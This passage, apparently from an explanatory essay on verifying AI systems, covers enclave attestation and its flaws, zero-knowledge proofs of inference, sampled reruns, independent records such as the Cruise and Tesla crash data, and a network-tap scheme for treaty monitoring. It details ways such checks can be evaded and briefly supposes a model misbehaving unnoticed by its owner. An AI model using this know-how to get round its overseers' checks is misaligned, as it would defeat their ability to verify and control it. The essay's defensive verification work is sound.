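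A company may also keep important inputs private. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs that run in its enclaves, but not the models or the system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before each request. It records hashes of both in an outside log, so a researcher can tell when a prompt changes but can't read it. If the CV screener is a language model, its system prompt may contain an unfair preference, and a monitor would need to read it.

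### Putting the machine out of the provider's reach

The most direct way to protect against physical attacks is to move the machine to a neutral site. The CV provider could easily rent the 83 hours of computing it needs each year from a cloud company with no stake in the result.

The monitor then needs to know that the machine is at the neutral site, which ordinary attestation does not show. Google publishes its start-up software, so anyone can run it on a computer at home and obtain a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a related weakness, which lets an attacker silently redirect a connection from a genuine server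 to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying a report to its connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

Sakurai proposes that the host certify its own machines. The host reads the unique identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate containing it. When the monitor receives a report, it checks the chip maker's signature as usual and then checks that the processor identifier in the report matches one the host has certified. If the provider extracts a key from one of its own servers, the forged report will contain that server's identifier, which the host never certified. Every operation in the prototype took less than 10 milliseconds. The host can also withdraw a certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip maker. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud companies.

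All of these schemes assume that the host guards its machines honestly, so the audited party must not be the host. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, Trail of Bits found that reports in WhatsApp's system were not tied to processors under Meta's control. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines in a log that Cloudflare keeps. This stops an outsider from posing as Meta, but it does not protect against Meta itself, which runs the machines and writes the list. Meta's white paper also treats collusion between the company and its hardware suppliers as out of scope.

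A neutral site is easy to find for a CV screener, but few companies can run the largest AI models, and most of them either built the model or compete with the company that did. Google could hardly send Gemini's parameters to a rival's data centre, because the rival would have physical access to the hardware.

#### Seals and inspections

If the machine has to stay with the provider, the monitor can make tampering visible by sealing the server's case, as nuclear inspectors seal containers, or by installing cameras. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that inspectors must check such cameras on site and that a sophisticated attacker can still bypass them.

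If the provider had the server before the monitor sealed it, the provider may already have copied the signing key, which would let it forge reports without breaking the seal. The monitor should therefore seal a new machine or have the machine's keys reset after sealing, which some Intel processors allow. The monitor also won't discover a broken seal until its next visit, so with yearly inspections, one broken seal could invalidate up to a year of reports.

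#### Chips from several makers

The monitor could have the same audit run on chips from different makers and accept the result only if it is the same on all of them. Suppose it uses three makers, and each maker's chips have an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A forger would need all three to be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But one compromised chip is enough to leak the secret test CVs, so the chance of a leak rises from 10% with a single maker to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, with three.

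The Ritual engineer describes the same trade-off for networks of enclaves, where each additional operator makes results more reliable and secrets less safe. Software can split a secret among several machines so that none holds all of it, but this makes the computation much slower.

If one company owns all the machines, using several chip makers does not make the risks of compromise independent. TEE.fail affects Intel, AMD and Nvidia products, so a provider with one server from each maker could attack them all. Using several makers protects the monitor against a dishonest chip company, but it also needs separately owned hosts in case the owner of the machines is dishonest.

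#### Open chip designs

OpenTitan and Caliptra are public designs for the part of a chip that checks start-up software and protects keys. Because they are public, outside engineers can look for mistakes and backdoors in a component that chip companies usually keep secret. Gloria Z notes that such designs already appear in commercial products, including Chromebooks, and considers open hardware the best way to build enclaves that hostile parties could share.

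An open design does not show that the factory built the chip as drawn, and the owner can still attack the memory outside it. Somebody also has to create the keys. In one line of research, each chip would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, leaving no stored key to copy, and probing the chip tends to destroy the key. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year research programme on such a signing chip, but a complete enclave built on these principles has not yet passed a feasibility study.

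#### Withdrawing trust quickly

When a flaw is in firmware, as some are, a monitor can refuse reports from old versions. In August 2025 researchers told AMD about a flaw that let a machine's host forge reports without touching the hardware. The flaw became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version a monitor should now accept for each.

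So for at least three months, a few people knew how to forge reports that every monitor would have accepted. A monitor that keeps dated reports in a witnessed log can at least identify which ones to discount. Meta's system publishes a signed list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list expires after 24 hours. In an audit, someone other than the provider should maintain that list, since the provider has a reason to be slow to update it.

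Quick withdrawal does not help against the physical attacks, because most enclave hardware now in service has a known physical weakness that cannot be fixed, and a monitor would have to refuse all of it.

### From a bias audit to a treaty

For a yearly bias audit of the CV system, the remaining risk is tolerable if the enclave runs at a neutral host and the monitor has checked what the measurement covers. To forge a report, the provider would have to corrupt the host or the chip maker, and it has easier ways to cheat, such as altering CVs before they reach the enclave. Even in the provider's own building, an enclave turns a quiet change to a database into deliberate fraud that requires equipment, specialist skills and probably several employees who could later talk.

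An audit of a leading AI company is harder to protect. The company has the engineers to physically attack the hardware, may own the data centre, and is likely to be an important customer of the chip maker whose signature the monitor relies on. A false safety result could be worth billions to it. An enclave can still protect secret test questions from accidental leaks and casual snooping, but a monitor should not base a finding of safety on the chip's signature alone.

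Under a treaty between states, each of these protections could fail. Gloria Z notes that a government may have had physical access to the machines long before inspectors arrived, and may have influence over chip companies and the help of an intelligence service. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so a rival state inspecting American data centres would have to trust keys that American companies control. American inspectors would have the same problem with a rival's chips. Ruiloba Portilla lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for evidence from chips, and describes one alternative in which both sides jointly secure a separate computing cluster and run the tests there.

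Gloria Z thinks enough money and scrutiny could fix most of the technical weaknesses, and that commercial demand for private AI services will pay for part of the work. But that demand gives companies little reason to defend against a hostile state. It also doesn't settle how to trust the chip makers' keys or how to rule out a second machine that nobody is monitoring.

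## Proofs and recomputation that do not rely on the owner's word

A provider that owns the server may be able to forge a chip's report. Two other checks still work because they test the computation and don't depend on the machine that ran it. The provider can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision, which the monitor checks without seeing the model. Alternatively, the monitor can have a random sample of decisions rerun on a machine it trusts.

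### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The provider of the CV system first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's parameters. When the system rejects the warehouse applicant, the provider produces a proof that the committed model gives the applicant's CV a score of 0.38. Anyone can check this proof with a short program, without learning the parameters. The program accepts the proof only if the committed model does give that score, apart from a negligible chance of error.

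To make the file, the provider rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, handle rounding this way. The number b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number if

2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c.

A provider can prove that it rounded 38/5 = 7.6 to 8 by showing that 2 × 38 + 5 = 2 × 5 × 8 + r, where r is a whole number from 0 to 9. Here r is 1. If the provider claimed 7, r would have to be 11, which is too large. Exponentials and similar functions are awkward to write as equations, so the provider proves that each input and its output appear together in a published table.

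A language model needs a huge number of these equations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters. That is too many to check one by one, so the provider encodes the values as polynomials and commits to those. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If any step is false, the equations between the polynomials fail almost everywhere, and a test at one random point will almost certainly expose the error. Both sides compute that point by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far, so the provider cannot choose a convenient one. In Solberg's analysis, a cheating provider has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of success per attempt.

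### The first designs for audits

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to benchmark scores. One of their examples is résumé-screening software, which outsiders cannot test because it has no public interface. The provider runs the benchmark, records each input and output, and makes a proof for each pair, with the same model hash in every proof. A reader can add up the proved answers, or the provider can make one further proof that reveals only the overall result, such as a selection ratio. If a customer later challenges a decision, the provider must prove that the model with that hash produced it.

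Proving time depended heavily on the model. A proof took 0.3 seconds for a neural network with 3,600 parameters and 2.9 seconds for a small random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. For nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, it took 46 minutes per token. If the CV system were a random forest of that size, proving all 100,000 decisions would take one machine about 81 hours a year. In 2024, proofs were therefore practical for simple scoring models but not for language models.

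Slow proofs don't have to delay decisions, because the provider can answer the applicant at once and make the proof later, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". But a late proof shows only that the committed model can produce the answer, and the provider may have used another model at the time. A fair model and a biased one would probably both reject a weak candidate, so one successful challenge is poor evidence that the provider used the committed model. Random challenges across many applicants would eventually reach someone on whom the two models disagree.

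Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended the method to training in a protocol called ZkAudit. It has two stages:

1. The provider publishes hashes of its training examples. A public source of random numbers fixes the order of training, so the provider cannot pick an order that suits it. The provider then proves each training step and publishes a commitment to the finished model.
2. An auditor sends a function to run on the data and the model, such as a count of training examples by sex. The provider runs it privately and publishes the answer with a proof.

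The auditor sees only the answer and the model's general design, never the data or the parameters. Checking whether a film recommender was suppressing a title cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. An audit of how the recommender would behave under changed inputs or settings cost $8,456, because the provider had to prove the training twice. An audit of demographic balance in 1,020 training photographs cost $108. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers compare these costs with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit, but the comparison favors the method because the models were tiny.

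Proving every training step remains slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report a system that needs two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by having the provider prove only that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chose. For models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, proving the covered operations on 512 tokens took 16 to 131 seconds. This is much faster, but it gives the auditor no information about which CVs the provider trained on.

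### Proofs for large models in November 2026

Proofs of ordinary use have improved much faster. On 2 November Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). No published proof covers a larger model.

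Solberg's Sable proves longer texts on smaller models. The table compares both systems with nanoGPT and with zkLLM (2024). The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System and model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' method, nanoGPT, one token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds | Not given |
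| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Not given |
| FlashProve, 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | 19 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | 72 to 94 times |
| Sable, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds | 41 to 50 times |

The two slowdowns are not comparable because Anthropic measured against a standard serving program on eight GPUs, while Solberg measured against Sable's own software running the same whole-number model. FlashProve's nine seconds per request is an average over batches of 24 requests, and each batch takes nearly four minutes.

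At 1,000 tokens per applicant, FlashProve would need about ten and a half days on one GPU to prove the CV system's 100,000 decisions for the year, and the proofs would fill 1.9 terabytes. But FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and a two-page CV with a job description would often be longer. Sable accepts up to 16,384. At 4,096 tokens per applicant, Sable would need 107 days on one GPU and cost about $6,400, based on Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per request.

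Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. The CV provider would reach that number in about ten weeks if applications arrived evenly. Solberg therefore intends Sable for open models, and for checkers such as auditors who can handle proofs of roughly 110 to 500 MB.

Xia and colleagues explain why proofs take so much computation and memory. AI chips are fast because they calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider also has to commit to every intermediate value, which can take far more memory than the model itself. Sealed hardware slowed models by only 1% to 17% in the tests described earlier, so it will usually be cheaper where the monitor trusts the machine's host. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly assigns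 full proofs to on-demand audits, sampling to systems with heavy traffic, and sealed hardware to cases where the parties are willing to trust the chip.

#### The proved model and the one people use

Proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, but companies normally run language models with rounded decimals, so the provider's proof covers a slightly different model. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in FlashProve's tests, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

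If an honest provider of a CV-screening model used the whole-number version for its proofs but a different version for its decisions, it would be unable to prove some of them. It would therefore have to screen applicants with the whole-number version, and the monitor should audit that version for bias. The loss of quality may be acceptable, since Solberg measured a drop of at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic for two newer models.

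A buyer should also ask how much of a reply the proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checks one token per request, which is enough if the screener answers "shortlist" or "reject" but not if it writes an assessment. An optional mode checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve assumes that the model always picks the most likely token, while Sable can prove replies whose tokens are chosen at random using an agreed seed.

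#### What a monitor still has to trust

The monitor has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the provider's computer. The 2024 designs use shared random numbers from a public ceremony, and someone who knew all the secrets behind those numbers could fake proofs. One honest participant out of more than 75 is enough to prevent this. FlashProve and Sable rely on hashes and need no ceremony.

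Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow checker in Lean that accepts only statements the security theorem covers. The fast checker for daily use agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but the theorem does not cover the fast checker. A monitor with few proofs to check could use the slow checker.

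### Rerunning a random sample

A monitor that can obtain the model does not need proofs. The provider commits to each CV and score when it makes the decision, for example in a witnessed log. At the end of the year, the monitor draws records at random, obtains the CVs, checks them against their hashes and has the committed model score them again on a machine the monitor trusts. The draw must come after the commitments, so that the provider cannot correct only those records.

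How many records to draw follows from the spot-check formula used earlier for applicants' emails. If a share f of the records is false, a 95% chance of finding at least one in n random checks requires (1 − f)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

With f = 0.001, the result is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or about 3,000.

| False records among 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
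|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | 44 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 459 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When the share of false records, f, is small, 3/f closely approximates the number of checks in the 95% column. The number of applicants hardly matters, since a provider with ten million applicants and 0.1% false records would also face about 3,000 checks. At three seconds per CV, rerunning 3,000 CVs takes two and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for the whole year's CVs.

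Sampling is a poor way to find a single falsified record. If the provider had falsified only the warehouse applicant's record, the monitor would have to rerun 95,000 records for a 95% chance of checking it. The applicant would do better to demand a proof or a rerun of that one decision.

The provider also has to let its parameters run on someone else's machine, which may be harder to negotiate than the computing time. A neutral host could hold the model, or several companies could rerun the same request and settle disagreements step by step. Xia and colleagues note that rerunning the request works even if only one of those companies is honest.

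### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round decimals after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Added from the left, the sum is 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Added from the right, it is 101, because 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8 and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

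Operators can remove most of this variation by fixing the hardware and software. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, checks it and rolls back when it finds a mismatch. Operators can request repeatable answers only where they need them, such as in audits. The monitor could then require identical results. This is difficult for a provider that uses several kinds of GPU, so its monitor needs to allow for some variation.

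*IMMACULATE* (2026) starts from the observation that rounding errors have a stable, predictable spread, while swapping the model produces larger and more regular deviations. Language model replies are hard to compare because one different token early in a reply changes everything after it. So Karvonen and colleagues feed the provider's whole reply into the trusted model and measure, at each position, how far the provider's token is from the one the trusted model would have chosen.

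Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the provider and the monitor must agree on a seed that fixes the random numbers. Each candidate token's total is its score from the model plus the product of its random number and a setting called the temperature, and the model picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the monitor computes 2.10 + 0.30 = 2.40 for "reject" and 1.95 + 0.46 = 2.41 for "shortlist", but the provider recorded "reject". Rounding could easily explain this margin of 0.01, but a margin of 1.5 would need another explanation.

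To learn how large honest margins get, the researchers ran three open models on different GPUs and set-ups, with about a million tokens for each configuration. They then tested the method on altered runs, allowing it to wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. It separated models compressed to 4 bits from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs, so the monitor has to pool many tokens.

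Mixed hardware weakened the test for one model. When the honest runs came from two kinds of GPU, the standard score could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though a score that gives more weight to rare large deviations could. One widely used program also differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit compression did. The researchers left it out of the honest group in their main results, so the tolerance partly reflects a judgment about which differences are acceptable, and a provider would want a say in that judgment.

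#### Tolerance and the sample size

The figure of 3,000 checks assumes that a false record always fails and an honest one always passes. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest records, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms. If 0.1% of a provider's records were false, they would add about three failed checks, which the monitor could not distinguish from chance variation. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, the checks could wrongly flag only about 1 in 58,000 honest records.

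A wide tolerance can be enough if the monitor is looking for gross falsification. If the logged score is 0.38 and the rerun gives 0.83, rounding cannot explain the difference. But a wide tolerance leaves room for small changes near the cut-off. Suppose 100,000 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 0.50, and the monitor accepts differences of 0.01. About 1,000 applicants then score between 0.50 and 0.51, and the provider can reject any of them by logging a slightly lower score. Honest rounding should move scores up about as often as down, so the monitor should check whether the logged scores for any one group tend to be lower than the rerun scores.

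*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that rounding errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, were large enough for attackers to exploit. The errors grew with the length of the recomputed stretch.

#### Cheaper evidence from inside the model

The provider can also record a short fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression this way. A fingerprint shows that the committed model processed the CV and the word "reject" together, but not that it generated the word. A recruiter could have written the rejection, and the provider could then have run the model on the CV and the rejection to get a valid fingerprint.

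*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that falls between proofs and reruns. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the model. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking about 12, compared with more than six minutes to make a zkLLM proof for a model of the same size. However, each check exposes some of the model's parameters, and one path can miss a false step elsewhere.

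### Where both checks stop

A proof or a matching rerun ties an output to a committed model and a particular input, but it covers only the steps that the provider included. In South and colleagues' language-model test, the software that splits text into tokens ran outside the proof, and a CV parser could also run outside it. If the parser drops four years of experience from a two-column CV, the provider can still produce a valid proof of the resulting low score.

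Neither check shows that the provider uses the committed model for everyone. The provider could prove the decisions it logs and screen the remaining applicants with something else. Giving every applicant a proof with their decision would close most of this gap, if enough applicants, or an organisation acting for them, checked the proofs.

The test itself may also be a poor one. South and colleagues warn that a provider could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, honestly serve that model, and pass every check. Poisoned training data can also pass ZkAudit's checks. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier cryptographic fairness audits either overlooked ways for a dishonest provider to pass or had other shortcomings.

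Adding invented applicants to the log may be the easiest way to cheat. Suppose the system shortlists 5,000 of 50,000 men and 3,750 of 50,000 women, a ratio of 0.75. The provider adds 272 fictitious women with excellent CVs, and the committed model shortlists all of them. The ratio rises to 0.80, just enough to clear the usual American threshold. In a random sample of 3,000 records, the monitor would draw about eight of these women, and all eight would pass the rerun. The monitor would discover that they were fictitious only by trying to contact them.

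## Recording the facts at their source

Hashes, proofs and reruns all rely on the provider's records, so they do not reveal whether an applicant was invented or left out. To fix this, someone other than the audited party can record events as they happen, or at least hold a copy of the record. Who had the recording mattered a great deal in two crashes involving automated cars.

### Cruise's video

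On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car's cameras recorded all of this, and Cruise held the recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired, later described how the footage reached outsiders (Cruise, 2024). The police could have impounded the car that night, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a 14-second clip that did not show the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which did show the dragging, was ready on Cruise's systems at 2:14 a.m., and Cruise's staff learned that it was available at 6:28.

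Cruise briefed federal, state and city officials that day. In several meetings its staff played, or tried to play, the full video over a poor internet connection. They then waited for questions and did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, received a copy of the video within hours, but the written reports Cruise sent it after one day and after ten days left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, waited ten days for the video. It said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit.

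The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. It could not establish which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. Smith (2024) wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none from General Motors, which was also the firm's client.

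A year later, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to suspend the charge for three years while the company complied with their conditions. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

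Nobody altered the video, so a published hash would have changed nothing. If the police had copied the data before releasing the car, or if the car had sent its recording to the regulators automatically, what Cruise's staff chose to mention would have mattered much less.

### Tesla's crash data

In the Tesla case, the recording came out because the car's computer survived outside the company's control. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car had sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

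When Benavides's family and Angulo sued, Tesla said it could not find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then acknowledged that it had held a copy all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy and denied that it had hidden anything. Tesla also argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

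A deleted file's contents usually stay on the storage chip until something else overwrites them, which is why the specialist could succeed. An applicant rejected by the CV-screening system has nothing comparable to examine, because the only computer involved belongs to the provider.

### Flight recorders

An airline pays for its planes' flight recorders but does not decide what they record or who opens them, because regulations settle both before any accident. The regulations list what an airliner must record, such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and require a recorder that survives a crash. After an accident, government investigators take the recorder and read it in a laboratory they choose.

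A recorder also has to keep its data until investigators can retrieve it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody switched it off after landing, so it recorded over the event. The EU's six-month minimum for AI logs creates the same risk, because the logs of an incident could be deleted before anyone investigates it.

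An equivalent for the CV system would be a small program, written to a regulator's specification, that copies each incoming CV and outgoing decision. An airline's sealed box is a poor model for it, though, because altitude readings contain no trade secrets. A copy of everything that enters and leaves an AI system would contain personal data and possibly enough answers for someone to imitate the model. To be acceptable to the provider, the program would have to record the facts without taking the data off the provider's systems.

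### An instrument that both sides must trust

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds one. They could measure its gamma rays, but the spectrum (the amount of radiation at each energy) would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The host country therefore needs to know that the instrument reveals only whether the container holds a warhead, while the inspectors need to know that the instrument is genuine and would not approve a container of scrap.

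CIVET, an American system, handles this with what arms controllers call an information barrier. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how a detector reads the radiation and passes the data to a deliberately simple computer, which both sides can inspect in full. The computer runs analysis software that the two sides developed together, and it shows the inspectors only "go" or "no go", not the spectrum. A related device, TRIS, is simpler still. Its custom hardware performs a single operation on a compressed spectrum, so both sides have less to check.

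The inspector may fear that a machine built by the host has a hidden switch that always produces "go", and the host may fear that one built by the inspector has a hidden memory. One remedy is for the host to deliver, say, ten identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The machine that measured the warhead never leaves the host's country. If the host rigged one copy, there would be a 10% chance that the inspector picks it for the measurement and a 90% chance that it ends up in the inspector's laboratory.

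That arithmetic holds only if dismantling a machine exposes the trick, which becomes less likely as the machine gets more complicated. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, which added no parts and was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya writes that after three decades of effort, arms-control researchers have not built mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips.

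### Taps on an AI data centre

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours international limits on AI, draws a practical conclusion from that record. Rival states should stop trying to agree on one chip that both can trust. Each should use its own chips and check the other's output. The paper is a working draft, written partly to attract corrections, and sets out a system for a treaty between, for example, the United States and China. It works as follows:

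1. Inspectors install network taps, devices that copy traffic without interrupting it, on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world.
2. Each tap hashes the traffic in small batches and sends out only the hashes. Its circuits do nothing else and accept no new software.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
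4. Later, the inspector chooses hashes at random, and the host has to bring the matching data into an evaluation room inside its own building.
5. The room holds at least three separate computers: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and judges whether it broke the rules.
6. The room releases a result only if the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, the result may be no more than the list of hashes that they checked.

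The host needs to be sure that a tap made by its rival sends out only hashes. A splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends, and the host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check them. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses, so the host converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times of its own choosing. Another splitter returns a copy of the result to the tap, so that the inspector can confirm that the host did not change the data. Both sides have to trust only passive parts, such as splitters and one-way links, and a microscope is enough to inspect a splitter.

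The evaluation room uses a similar method for heavy computing. Rerunning a large model requires fast chips that neither side can fully check. A small, simple device therefore gives the fast machine the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, so a sabotaged machine cannot fake a match.

If the host cannot produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the host may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation. Even a deliberate breakdown can pass one bit of information to the inspector, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many breakdowns to tolerate.

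All of this depends on guarding the building, and Cankaya does not rely on seals alone. The inspectors would continuously monitor who enters and which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, the outside perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. They would also check the simple optical parts at random and replace them quickly if a laboratory wanted to take one apart.

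#### Costs

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on the much faster links between servers inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, even if they captured only random samples. Guards, sensors and evaluation rooms would cost extra. Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for example, records its network traffic with 60 such devices.

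The checking itself could take little computing power, because the number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre, just as it did not grow with the number of applicants in the CV system. Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs answering 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of them only made zero-knowledge proofs, they could check about 11,000 requests daily using a method from 2024 and a fairly small model. If no check failed that day, the monitor could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of requests broke the rules. But 0.028% of 17 billion is still nearly five million requests a day, so a treaty that bans a few especially dangerous uses would need targeted checks as well.

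#### Objections

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised several problems with *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The most basic is that the system governs only machines that a state has enrolled. If a government and its companies can build a data centre that the inspectors do not know about, the taps on other data centres will not detect it. Cankaya agrees, and treats chip tracking as a separate problem whose solutions are more political than technical.

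One commenter thought that monitoring would drive work to unmonitored machines. Exact reruns require all software to behave identically each time, which could make monitored computing slow and expensive for honest users too. Cankaya replied that several widely used programs for running models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter agreed about running models but not about training them, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya suggests monitoring the use of models first and, for now, relying on audits of models after training.

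False alarms are a harder problem. The design assumes that a state wants to cheat secretly, so it will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the damage from exposure exceeds the expected gain. That works if an alarm means cheating, but some of the rules would require AI programs to judge what a model was used for, and such programs make mistakes. A patient cheat could set off alarms no more often than the normal false-alarm rate until the inspectors learned to ignore them. Cankaya acknowledges that the two sides need an agreed procedure for telling a malfunction from a violation, but the draft does not supply one.

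Another reader asked about a model that misbehaves without its owner's knowledge. The model's traffic would match the hashes, its computations would rerun correctly, and the threat of sanctions might not deter it.

The host might also smuggle information past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power supply. Cankaya thinks that keeping these hidden channels below about a kilobit per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At that speed, copying out a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text per second, enough for a steady stream of written answers from a secret model.

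### Work that nobody declared

The taps are meant to ensure completeness, meaning that the evidence covers everything that happened. Gloria Z defines it for a data centre as an upper limit on the computing power that the owner's declarations leave out. Unknown chips can push undeclared computing power past that limit, and so can known chips that do undeclared work part of the time.

Sealed hardware does not solve this, because the owner can start a second virtual machine (a program that behaves like a separate computer) beside the one described in the chip's report. Software in one sealed region cannot inspect another, so the first machine cannot report the second.

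A small hidden share can matter a great deal. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part performs

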